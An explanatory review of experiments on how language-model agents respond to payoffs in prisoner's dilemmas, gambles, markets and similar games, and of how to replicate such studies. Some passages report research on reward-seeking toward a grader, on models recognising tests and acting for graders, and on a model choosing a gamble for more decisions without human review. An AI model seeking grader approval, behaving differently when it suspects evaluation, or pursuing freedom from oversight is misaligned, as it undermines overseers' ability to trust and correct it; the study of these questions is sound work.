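Two studies by overlapping teams tested how the scale of the payoffs affects choices. Both used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are penalties, so lower is better. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10.

The earlier study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), multiplied all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese, with 40 games per setting. As the penalties shrank, GPT-4o defected more, Mistral Large tended to defect less, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern.

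Some of this may be due to misunderstanding. Huynh and colleagues think that, in Vietnamese, Claude misread the smallest penalties and tried to make them larger. They also describe the numbers as rewards in one place and penalties in another, which reverses which action counts as cooperation.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, told the models clearly that the numbers were penalties and ran a much larger experiment. Each of five models played against a copy of itself at ten payoff scales, from 0.01 to 1,000, and in five languages, for a total of 200,000 decisions. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation and told each agent to minimize its total penalty. It also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table shows how often the models cooperated at five of the ten scales.

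| Model (percent cooperating) | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 |

For all five models, cooperation varied across the ten scales by more than chance would explain. The difference between the highest and lowest rates was 8 percentage points for Claude and 64 for Grok. The average across all five models varied by only 15 points because their rates often moved in opposite directions, so the average alone badly understates Grok's response.

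These shifts differ from how people respond to stakes. In experiments on people, larger stakes usually have modest effects, which are clearest when the sums are large relative to income. Here, the biggest changes came at the bottom of the scale, where the penalties were fractions. Going from × 1 to × 10 changed no model's cooperation by more than 7 points.

Grok cooperated 81.5 percent of the time with the penalties scaled by 0.25, 63.0 percent at 0.5 and 80.9 percent at 1. A fixed habit competing with the penalties doesn't explain this pattern well either, because the habit should have mattered steadily less as the penalties grew, moving cooperation in one direction.

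The effect of the persona also depended on scale. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At larger scales, the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini and nearly disappeared for GPT. Qwen did the opposite of its persona throughout, cooperating 7 percent of the time as a "cooperative" agent and 80 percent as a "selfish" one. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is the interrogation story, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who cooperates with the police.

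Within each model, the scale effect also varied by a factor of about two across languages, and for four of the five models it was largest in English. These differences aren't good evidence about language itself, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximize its reward. Han and colleagues kept this error so that their prompts would match the published ones.

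They suggest several possible causes for the scale effect. The story and persona stay the same while the numbers change, fractional payoffs may be rare in training data, companies train their models differently, and models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. In a small check on Gemini, writing the same penalties with an extra decimal place changed cooperation by about 1 percentage point, while increasing the penalties tenfold changed it by 9.6 points. The number of decimal places therefore doesn't explain the effect for that model.

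### When the relative payoffs change

The 2025 study also included a public goods game in which the researchers did change the relative payoffs. Each of the three players could contribute 10 points, and with a multiplier of r, a contributor got back 10r/3 points from their own contribution.

| Multiplier r | Points returned to the contributor | Net cost of contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.67 | 6.33 |
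| 2.0 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 2.9 | 9.67 | 0.33 |

A player who cares only about her own points would contribute nothing at any of these multipliers. But all three models contributed more as the multiplier rose, in both languages and in most rounds, so they were evidently using the numbers in some way. With a higher multiplier, a player loses fewer points by contributing and the group gains more, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. It is also small, with 6 to 10 runs per setting.

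*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) offers the cleanest comparison because it varies both the scale of the payoffs and their relative sizes in the same game. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 3 and the other got 0. The researchers also told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 percent.

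Many models treated this similarity as the chance, s, that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s on average and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50 percent. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten changes these values to 20s and 10, which leaves the cutoff at 50 percent. But if each player gets 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 5s and defecting is still worth 1, so the cutoff falls to 20 percent.

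The results matched this arithmetic fairly well. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. With the original payoffs, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B began cooperating fully between 60 and 80 percent similarity. When cooperation gave the other player 3 or 7 extra points, they cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10 to 30 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 also began cooperating at lower similarity, but its cooperation still dropped at very high similarity. Kundu and colleagues collected only ten answers per setting, so the exact cutoffs are uncertain.

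GPT-5.4 mini defected under every version, but this doesn't mean that it ignored the payoffs. It generally reasoned that its choice couldn't affect the other agent's, and on that assumption defecting gives a higher payoff in all of these games. Changing the relative payoffs is a good test of whether a model responds to them only if the change alters which action is best under the model's own reasoning.

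These results may not conflict with the large effects of payoff scale that Han and colleagues found. Kundu and colleagues never used fractional payoffs, and multiplying payoffs by ten made little difference in Han and colleagues' study too. The wording and rules also differed a great deal. Without any information about similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 defected almost every time in the one-round game but cooperated about 40 percent of the time in the interrogation game with personas.

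Reasoning may also matter. When Kundu and colleagues gave Gemini more room to reason, it switched to cooperation more sharply, as it should according to the arithmetic. The Grok version with the very large scale effect was a non-reasoning model. Running the interrogation game at every scale with reasoning on and off would show whether the scale effect disappears when models work through the numbers.

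### Explaining the weak effect of promised rewards

If models always worked as hard as they could, no promise would improve their answers. This could explain the results for tips and piece rates, but not the writing results. Direct requests for effort had easily beaten a baseline prompt, so the models could write better than they did at baseline. Yet Zhou and Ackerman found that entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat entries written under the same baseline prompt only 48.6 percent of the time.

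Another possibility is that models don't believe the offers. Nobody can pay a trillion-dollar tip, and a model may well have learned that people don't pay $1,000 tips either. The tests of tips and piece rates can't rule this out, because they didn't vary how believable an offer was while keeping its size and wording the same.

The harmful causes are better evidence. They were no more real than the good ones, but the models wrote worse for the harmful ones, so they weren't ignoring every promised consequence. A model might still treat the whole competition as fiction and be reluctant to help a harmful cause even in fiction.

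A promised reward may be better understood as a cue, meaning text that makes some responses more likely whether or not anything is at stake. A request for maximum effort is a strong cue for careful writing, and a harmful cause is a cue for reluctance. This would also explain why the story about the mother's cancer treatment helped one model and not others, and why the word "cooperative" could reduce cooperation.

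This explanation can fit nearly any result, but an experimenter could test it by varying whether the payoff meets Smith's saliency condition, which requires rewards to depend on what the subject does. Two prompts would promise to fund the same children's hospital, one only if the essay wins and the other whatever happens. A model that is working for the hospital should write better when the money depends on winning, while one that is only responding to words about a hospital should write about equally well in both cases.

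The remaining explanation is that models have no motive to earn the reward. Zhou and Ackerman provide the best evidence for this, because they offered outcomes that each model had chosen over others and showed that better work was possible. Their interval is also consistent with a weak motive, and they tested only a few kinds of outcome. Still, researchers who rely on promised rewards to motivate models have good reason to doubt that the rewards have any effect.

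Stated payoffs can still be useful without such a motive. In the similarity experiment, the instruction to maximize points made the payoffs relevant, and most of the models then used the numbers to work out what to do. An evaluator who assigns an objective needs the agent to do the same, but an instruction doesn't guarantee it. The evaluator should therefore change the relative payoffs and check that the agent's choices change when the best action does.

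### Rewards that really arrive

None of these experiments delivered a promised reward. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) links the outcomes of gambles to GPU cores or dollars, but only by adding an explanation to the prompt. Su's office experiment provided real resources, but the agents didn't earn them.

Training scores change the model itself, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test of whether a model has learned to pursue them. The researchers trained models on invented documents about what their grader rewards, then checked whether the models' behavior changed to match. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while the company's leadership demanded honesty. Another version swapped the two.

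In tests with harmless coding features, models sought the grader's approval more after further reinforcement learning. A model's beliefs about its grader can therefore affect its behavior even if a promise of fifty cents doesn't. But these beliefs came from additional training, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary prompt could create the same incentive.

Paying a model after an ordinary experiment wouldn't show whether real payment changes its behavior. If a researcher donates money to charity once the conversation is over, the donation can't affect the answers the model has already given, and the model won't remember it next time. A test would require an agent with a memory, a series of tasks, and a balance it could check and spend. The researcher could then pay one group of agents what they earned and make another group the same promises without ever paying. If the paid agents worked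 better on later tasks even before they spent anything, the payments would be the likely reason.

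## Whether a model's choice shows a preference, a calculation or a remembered answer

Suppose a model playing the dictator game gives away half of its 100 dollars. It may prefer equal outcomes, it may have inferred that the prompt calls for a fair division, or it may have recognized the game and repeated the usual answer. The same three explanations apply when a model picks the gamble with the higher expected value. Consistent choices don't show which explanation is right, because a model that calculates correctly would also satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a standard test of consistency.

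An experimenter can separate the explanations by changing the game so that the other player receives only ten cents for each dollar the model gives away. A model with a preference only for equal payoffs would give away about 91 of its 100 dollars, leaving both players with about 9. A model maximizing the pair's total would keep everything. A model repeating the usual answer would still give away 50 dollars, and the other player would get 5.

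| Change to the game | Preference | Calculation | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New relative payoffs | Choice changes once the preferred outcome costs too much | Choice changes when the best action for the apparent goal changes | Choice stays the same while the game looks familiar |
| New wording, same game | Little change | Little change, unless the goal looks different or the arithmetic gets harder | Choice may change if the wording hides the game |
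| New setting, same outcomes | Choice carries over | Choice carries over if the apparent goal does | Choice may not carry over |
| Opposite objective | Model may resist | Choice reverses | Old answer may persist |

"Preference" here means a stable tendency to trade some outcomes for others. More than one explanation can apply to the same choice, as when a model remembers the formula for expected value and uses it to calculate with new numbers.

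### A sure amount or a gamble

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, researchers at Rethink Priorities asked models to choose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount ranging from 5 to 15 tokens. (These tokens are points in a game, not the word fragments that models process.) The researchers offered each sure amount 50 times. The basic prompt told the model to assess which option was better for it, but didn't tell it to maximize tokens.

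From these choices they estimated the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it would be equally likely to pick either option. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a model with a certainty equivalent of 8 would accept two tokens less than that to avoid the risk. A model that gambles against a sure 9 but accepts a sure 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk neutral. The estimates were 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

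The researchers then varied details that shouldn't affect a preference about risk. They wrote 37 structural versions, which kept the content but changed its form. Some replaced "50%" with "5 in 10 times", and others imitated a legal contract or a drill sergeant. They also wrote 31 semantic versions, which added a sentence such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer."

| Model | Repeated runs | Structural versions | Semantic versions | Order of options | Sure amounts shown together or separately |
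|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of numbers gives the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent in tokens. The other columns give the largest difference between versions, excluding the most extreme fifth of the structural and semantic versions. Larger numbers mean less stability. The researchers call Opus 5 the most stable of the four models, but their table shows that it was the least stable.

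They think newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate each option's expected value and pick the higher one. This calculation gives the same answer however the experimenter words the question. Older OpenAI models also came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

Most older models could already do the arithmetic, though. The researchers examined the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value, made by an older and a newer model from each of seven families. Eleven of the 14 models stated an expected value in at least 93 percent of these cases, and that value was rarely wrong. Several older models more often followed the story in the prompt instead of the number. Among choices that maximized expected value, 35 percent of GPT-4o's explanations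 ignored the story, compared with 93 percent of GPT-5.6's.

Consistent answers can also come from a fixed rule. When a bad result would close a bridge or cause a bank to be seized, some models avoided the gamble under nearly every wording, even though it had the higher expected value. They seem to have treated the threshold for closure or seizure as one they must never cross.

Large sums of money made even the steady models more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral when a gamble's expected value was $10, but at $10 million it gave up about 8 percent of that value to avoid the risk. The share Claude Sonnet 5 gave up rose from about 10 to 24 percent. The prompt stated the expected value, so these models did not have to calculate it. They may prefer caution with large sums, or they may be reproducing training data about people, who also become more cautious as real prizes grow.

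### Tokens that stand for something

In some other runs, the researchers told models that more tokens would bring them more GPU cores, the processors that models run on. In others, they said that more tokens would mean stronger steering of the model's later responses toward helpful and aligned behavior. When a model was choosing for a person, they told it that each token was worth 10 dollars. Nobody delivered any of these payoffs.

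The table shows how far the certainty equivalent moved for four of the nine models. A negative number means more caution, and an asterisk marks a statistically reliable change.

| Model | Own GPU cores | Own steering | Another AI's GPU cores | Another AI's steering | A person's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.51* | −1.06* | −0.89* | −1.18* | −0.10 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.29* | −0.73* | −0.28 | −0.59* | +0.39* |
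| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.67* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Across all nine models, 20 of the 42 usable comparisons showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were toward caution. Some models therefore respond to what the tokens stand for, but this doesn't show that Opus 5 has a preference for computing power. It may be risk-averse, value the tenth extra core less than the first, or have learned that decisions with real consequences call for caution. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate an agent's attitude to risk from how quickly a good loses value as the agent gets more of it.

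GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to interpret. It treated bare tokens, cores, steering and a person's money identically, valuing the twentieth unit of each exactly as much as the first. An agent that wanted these things would probably not value every unit equally, so the model was probably just maximizing the number in the prompt.

Opus 5's choices also depended on who would benefit. With no consequence attached, its certainty equivalent was 9.48 for another AI, 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a person. The prompt asked it to estimate what the person would prefer, and people tend to be cautious about risk. The lower figure for a person may therefore come from a calculation of that person's preferences.

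The models differed more in more realistic scenarios. In one, an AI system could choose between a guaranteed number of decisions out of every 100 that it could make without human review and a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 and wrote that it didn't value independent decision-making for its own sake. GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble's average was higher.

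Opus 5's answer looks more like a preference, since the model rejected the goal the numbers seemed to imply. But training could have taught it a rule about AI systems accepting oversight, and a model's written reasons don't always match what produced its choice. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, produced so many refusals that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. On the same autonomy question, its refusal rate was 89 percent when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first.

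### Whether the model follows the game

An experimenter needs to know that a model understood the game before interpreting its choice as a preference, a calculation or a remembered answer. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested this with an imaginary race between AI companies. In each round, a company chooses either to develop safely and advance 1 step or to develop unsafely and advance 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earns the company more in that round, whatever its rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

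The leader wins 100 points but may suffer a setback that wipes out its entire score. The chance of a setback equals a cap (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the leader was unsafe. With a cap of 60 percent, a leader that was unsafe in three of five rounds has a 36 percent chance of losing its entire score.

The researchers put questions about the race to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and collected 685 answers.

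| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Work out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could state how far an unsafe move advances a company, but it usually couldn't work out the companies' positions in the race after a move. If it can't track who is ahead, we can't infer from its choices how it prefers to act when it is ahead.

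Presenting the same race in equivalent ways also led to different play. In one test, the researchers added a card listing the immediate payoff, progress and risk for every pair of actions. The rate of unsafe choices rose from 52.0 to 60.8 percent, though the confidence intervals overlap. Only 3.3 percent of matched first-round choices changed, so most of the difference built up as early moves altered later rounds.

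In another test, the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and described the same race with several different stories. Six stories changed the model's play relative to an abstract version, by as much as 34 percentage points, when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. This is weak evidence about the effect of the letters themselves, because the researchers hadn't fully balanced the two codings across matched runs. The model also failed the comprehension check for this test, updating the state correctly only 12.5 percent of the time.

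Pham and colleagues also compared seven newer models with people, but they report the detailed audit only for Qwen2.5-7B. The newer models may well track the race better, but matching people's average wouldn't show that they play like people. For example, GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe moves in 54 percent of the first five rounds and people did in 56 percent. But people's choices depended mainly on the rival's previous move, while no single factor strongly predicted GPT-5.4-nano's.

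### Fixed levels and familiar tables

A model that follows the rules may still repeat a strategy it has learned. Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that models do this. One test was the beauty contest, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

Level-k theory describes how many steps ahead a player reasons. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22.2. Each further level brings the pick closer to zero, the game's equilibrium. People's first guesses average about 37, and different people stop at different levels.

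Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each size gave mostly one or two numbers as its answer, and the largest answered 44.44 at every temperature. In a ten-round public goods game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but when the end was known, it almost never cut its contribution in the last round. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning for the type of game and uses it throughout.

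These results could also come from a limited calculation. The average can't exceed 100, so the winning number can't exceed 66.7. If every player realizes this, the winning number can't exceed 44.4. The largest model may have taken only these two steps.

The steady contributions are ambiguous too, because each group consisted of copies of one model. When Teo told the largest model how much the others gave, it gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token they gave, much as people do. A player that responds this way has little reason to give less while its copies keep contributing. Programmed opponents that gradually cut their contributions would test whether the model adjusts its own. Teo also notes that in another researcher's benchmark, more capable models do defect in the last round, so his conclusion may not extend to them.

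Unfamiliar payoff tables are a more direct test of memory. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. Both should show heads half the time, as many textbooks explain. If a match on heads pays 3 points instead of 1, the player who wants a match should show heads only a third of the time. That guarantees an average of a third of a point per round. If the player still shows heads half the time, an opponent can reduce that average to zero.

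Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave randomly generated tables of this kind to Qwen3.5-9B. The model solved textbook games perfectly, but it succeeded on 34 percent of unnamed tables when each player had two actions, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. It succeeded if just one of its four attempts came close to the best strategy. Always choosing the action with the least bad worst case would have succeeded on 72 percent of the smallest tables. Solved examples lowered the model's success on these smallest tables from 34 to 10 percent.

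This is good evidence that the small model's skill at famous games didn't carry over to the random tables. But the random tables were probably harder as well as less familiar, since many require exact probabilities, while the answer to a prisoner's dilemma is a single action. A fairer comparison would keep the payoffs and remove only the game's name. Nie and colleagues also raised success on the five-action tables to 61 percent by training the model on solved games with two and three actions, so the model was able to learn at least an approximate calculation.

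*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a test in which models played tic-tac-toe under rewritten rules that left the underlying game unchanged. Some models played worse under some versions of the rules, but there was no consistent pattern, and the models often adapted. The researchers conclude that the models weren't relying only on memorized positions.

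### Prices near fundamental value

Markets provide more opportunities to observe how a model chooses, because prices respond to what the traders do. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) adapted a classic experiment in which people often create price bubbles. Each trader started with 4 shares and 100 units of cash. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 per period with equal probability, averaging 0.7, and cash earned 5 percent interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters redeemed each share for 14.

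At a price of 14, the average dividend gives a 5 percent return, the same as cash, so 14 is the fundamental value. Paying much more makes sense only for a trader who expects to sell at a still higher price.

In 19 human markets, the average price typically differed from 14 by about 21 (a mean squared distance of about 430). In markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the typical gap was less than 1. Henning and colleagues classed three of the other four models (Grok-2, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large) as closer to the human pattern, although their bubbles were much smaller than those in human markets.

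A model's price near 14 could come from a preference for safe trades, from dividing 0.7 by 0.05, from remembering a much-studied experiment, or from anchoring on the redemption value.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, help separate these explanations with a different market and 15 mostly newer models. Six agents forecast the price of an asset and earn more for accurate forecasts. The price in each period is

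(average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The price is 60, the fundamental value, if everyone forecasts 60, but it is about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so an optimistic forecast nearly comes true. Copies of Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60, but five of the models produced bubbles when they traded with their own copies, so staying near fundamental value isn't a general trait of language models.

The researchers then put one Gemini agent in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that reliably forms bubbles. Gemini first forecast 60 but soon started predicting what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 535.5 points per period, against 387.9 for the Qwen agents. A model repeating a remembered 60 would have earned nothing whenever the price was more than 7 away from 60, so Gemini was evidently responding to prices and earnings.

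Memory still played a part. When the researchers showed models the instructions and asked which experiment they came from, Gemini 3 Flash, o3, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could identify it. Gemini sometimes cited the price equation, which the instructions had left out. But no model showed knowledge of how high the human bubbles had gone, and none exactly reproduced the human results. Gemini seems to have based its forecasts on remembered information about how the market worked.

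### Demand effects and test recognition

People in an experiment may act generously because they guess that the experimenter is studying generosity. This is called a demand effect. The closest counterpart in a model is test recognition. If a prompt looks like a test, the model may behave as it would for a grader, because its training favored answers that graders approved of, even though it has no reputation to protect once the conversation ends.

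Recognizing a test is different from recognizing the game. A model may know the dictator game but assume that a student wants help with homework, or it may suspect a test in a game it has never seen. A model that recognizes the game can recall an answer, while recognizing a test can change its behavior even when it has no answer to recall.

A model may recognize the kind of game it is playing without showing this in its answer. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a model's internal activity during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A tool translates the activity at each step into the closest words, and words such as "strategy", "behavior" and the Chinese for "some players" kept appearing. The researchers take this as a sign that the model recognized an economic game. The paper is a case study of one round, and it doesn't show that the model thought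 it was being tested.

The semantic versions in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* come closer to testing for demand effects. Six of the added sentences gave the task a purpose, such as an AI safety evaluation, a gambling simulation or a study of reading comprehension. Others hinted at opposite answers by naming an audience, either a financial advisor or a poker group. The added sentences barely changed the answers of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, but shifted Opus 5's by up to 0.907 tokens.

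That figure combines all the sentences, so it doesn't show how Opus 5 reacted to the mention of a safety evaluation. It also leaves out the most extreme fifth of the 31 versions, or about six, which could include all the sentences about the purpose of the task. A model can't look especially good or bad by choosing 9 tokens over a gamble, so it would be better to test the same sentences on a seller that could cheat its customer.

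### Designing a test that can tell them apart

Disguising a game makes a remembered answer less likely. When Cook and colleagues turned the dictator game into a currency trader's pricing problem, offers fell toward zero. But a trader has different duties from someone dividing a windfall, so the disguise may have changed the apparent task as well as hidden the game. Several disguises help because they are unlikely to all change the apparent task in the same way. The experimenter can also show the disguised instructions to a fresh copy of the model and ask which experiment they resemble.

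New payoffs are most useful when they make the well-known answer wrong. An experimenter could keep the story of the prisoner's dilemma but change the numbers so that each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. A model that is trying to maximize its points but still defects is probably following the story instead of the numbers.

An experimenter can test whether a model is calculating by reversing its objective. If the model chose a gamble worth 10 tokens on average over a sure 8, it should take the 8 when asked to end up with as few tokens as possible on average. If it still gambles, it may have misread the instruction or be repeating a habit. If it switches, it can follow the assigned goal, but it may still have a preference that the instruction overrode.

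The experimenter therefore also needs runs with no stated objective. In some of Rethink Priorities' scenarios, including one about agricultural policy, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximize a particular quantity. The instruction partly replaced whatever had guided the earlier choices.

Comprehension checks should cover the current state of the game and the consequences of each action, since a model can recite rules it can't apply. The experimenter should put these questions to separate copies of the model, because asking them during the game could act as a hint. Every model in the study needs to pass the checks at the reasoning setting it will use in the game.

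A preference is the hardest explanation to establish, because an instruction or a learned rule can produce the same choice. The best evidence would be a model that passes the comprehension checks and, without being given an objective, gives up about the same amount for an equal split across several disguised versions of the game and several price levels. GPT-4o's guilt weight hasn't met that standard, because it comes from three well-known games.

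## What counts as replication when the subject is a model

Economists trust an experimental result more when other researchers repeat the experiment on new subjects and find the same effect. Laboratory economics has a fairly good record of replication. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 studies published in two leading economics journals between 2011 and 2014. They chose the most important finding of each study, posted their plans in advance, and recruited enough people to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven findings, or 61 percent, were again statistically significant in the same direction, compared with 36 percent in a similar psychology project. But the new effects in economics averaged only 66 percent of the original size, and four were close to zero.

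Camerer and colleagues suggest that two sets of practices may have helped results in experimental economics replicate. Experimental economists pay their subjects substantial sums and don't deceive them, which may make subjects more responsive and reduce differences between research teams. Early experimenters also persuaded journals to print full instructions and even raw data, so other researchers could repeat their work.

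How much credit these practices deserve is uncertain. Gneezy thinks economists' more rigorous procedures "probably" explain the gap between the fields. Michael Kirchler, one of Camerer's coauthors, went further in Caltech's *Experimental Economics*, saying that the field's culture "ensures reliable results". Camerer and his coauthors warn in their paper against firm conclusions about the two fields. With only 18 studies, the 95 percent interval around 61 percent runs from about 36 to 83 percent, so its lower end reaches the psychology figure. The comparison also can't separate the effect of payment from that of honesty, published instructions or the kinds of findings each field studies.

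Sample sizes explain some of the failures. Vu (2023), in *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?*, notes that replicators usually base their sample size on the original estimate. An overestimate makes the new sample too small, so it may miss a real effect, and the larger samples that follow underestimates don't make up for this because the chance of success can't rise above 100 percent. A model of this problem predicted a 60 percent replication rate for economics, almost exactly what Camerer and colleagues found. For psychology it predicted 55 percent, which is higher than the observed rate, so something else must have lowered the rate there, though not necessarily a lack of payment or honesty.

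Experiments on models should be easier to repeat than experiments on people. The prompt contains all the instructions, a researcher can publish code that runs the whole experiment, and large samples cost little to collect. But it is harder to say what a large sample from one model represents.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same prisoner's dilemma 1,000 times, each time in a new conversation. This is like asking one person the same question 1,000 times and erasing her memory after each answer. The researcher learns a lot about how she answers that question, but nothing about how other people would.

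*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the same distinction. Answers from new conversations may be independent draws from one model's range of answers, but treating them as answers from different people overstates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, which is a single answer, from the unit of analysis, which is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion and could be a prompt, a conversation or a model. If the claim is that this model cooperates 97 percent of the time with this exact prompt, 1,000 runs are 1,000 useful observations. A claim about how the model plays the prisoner's dilemma in general requires a sample of wordings, and a claim about language models requires a sample of models. Using the number of answers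 as the sample size for a claim about wordings or models is called pseudoreplication.

The design effect measures how much information a researcher loses when answers come in groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r.

Here m is the number of answers in each group and r is the correlation between answers in the same group. The effective number of observations is the total number of answers divided by the design effect.

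If a researcher runs ten wordings of a game 100 times each, and answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 1,000 answers then give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The margin of error is about 17 percentage points if the model cooperates half the time, compared with 3 points for 1,000 independent answers.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Total answers | Effective observations |
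|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |

Writing more wordings helps a great deal more than running the same ten more often, which adds little. The problem is worst for very consistent models. If a model always gives the same answer to a given wording but different answers to different wordings, r is 1 and the 1,000 runs are worth only ten observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

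Researchers can also treat models as the groups. According to *GYROval*, tests that should have a 5 percent false positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent when researchers compare only 11 to 20 models. Lin advises researchers with fewer than five models to describe those models and not generalize to others.

Copies that interact create a similar problem within a market. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of a Qwen model discuss a budget in pairs for 30 rounds, then answer an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that received the same background documents but never talked. Copies that spent the 30 rounds writing only to themselves showed roughly three-quarters of this extra shift, so much of it may come from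 having a long history of text rather than from conversation.

Zheng and colleagues estimated design effects of up to 1.91, which would make eight agents equivalent to about four independent ones. In some conditions they found no positive correlation. Researchers can't know in advance which case applies, so it is safest to count each group as one observation. In Erlei and Meub's experiment, that means counting markets instead of the eight traders in each.

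### Four ways to repeat an experiment

Researchers use the word replication for several kinds of repetition, which support different claims.

| What the researcher does | What a matching result supports |
|---|---|
| Runs the same code again | The published numbers are right for this model and prompt |
| Rewords the instructions | The result doesn't depend on one phrasing |
| Changes the model | The result holds for more than one model |
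| Changes the game | The model has a broader tendency, such as fairness |

Running the same code again can catch programming errors and chance results, but it can't show whether the wording produced the result. GPT-4o's treatment of defectors reversed when its instructions changed, and a researcher could reproduce either result by keeping the instructions the same. But several recent models barely changed their choices across dozens of rewordings of a gamble.

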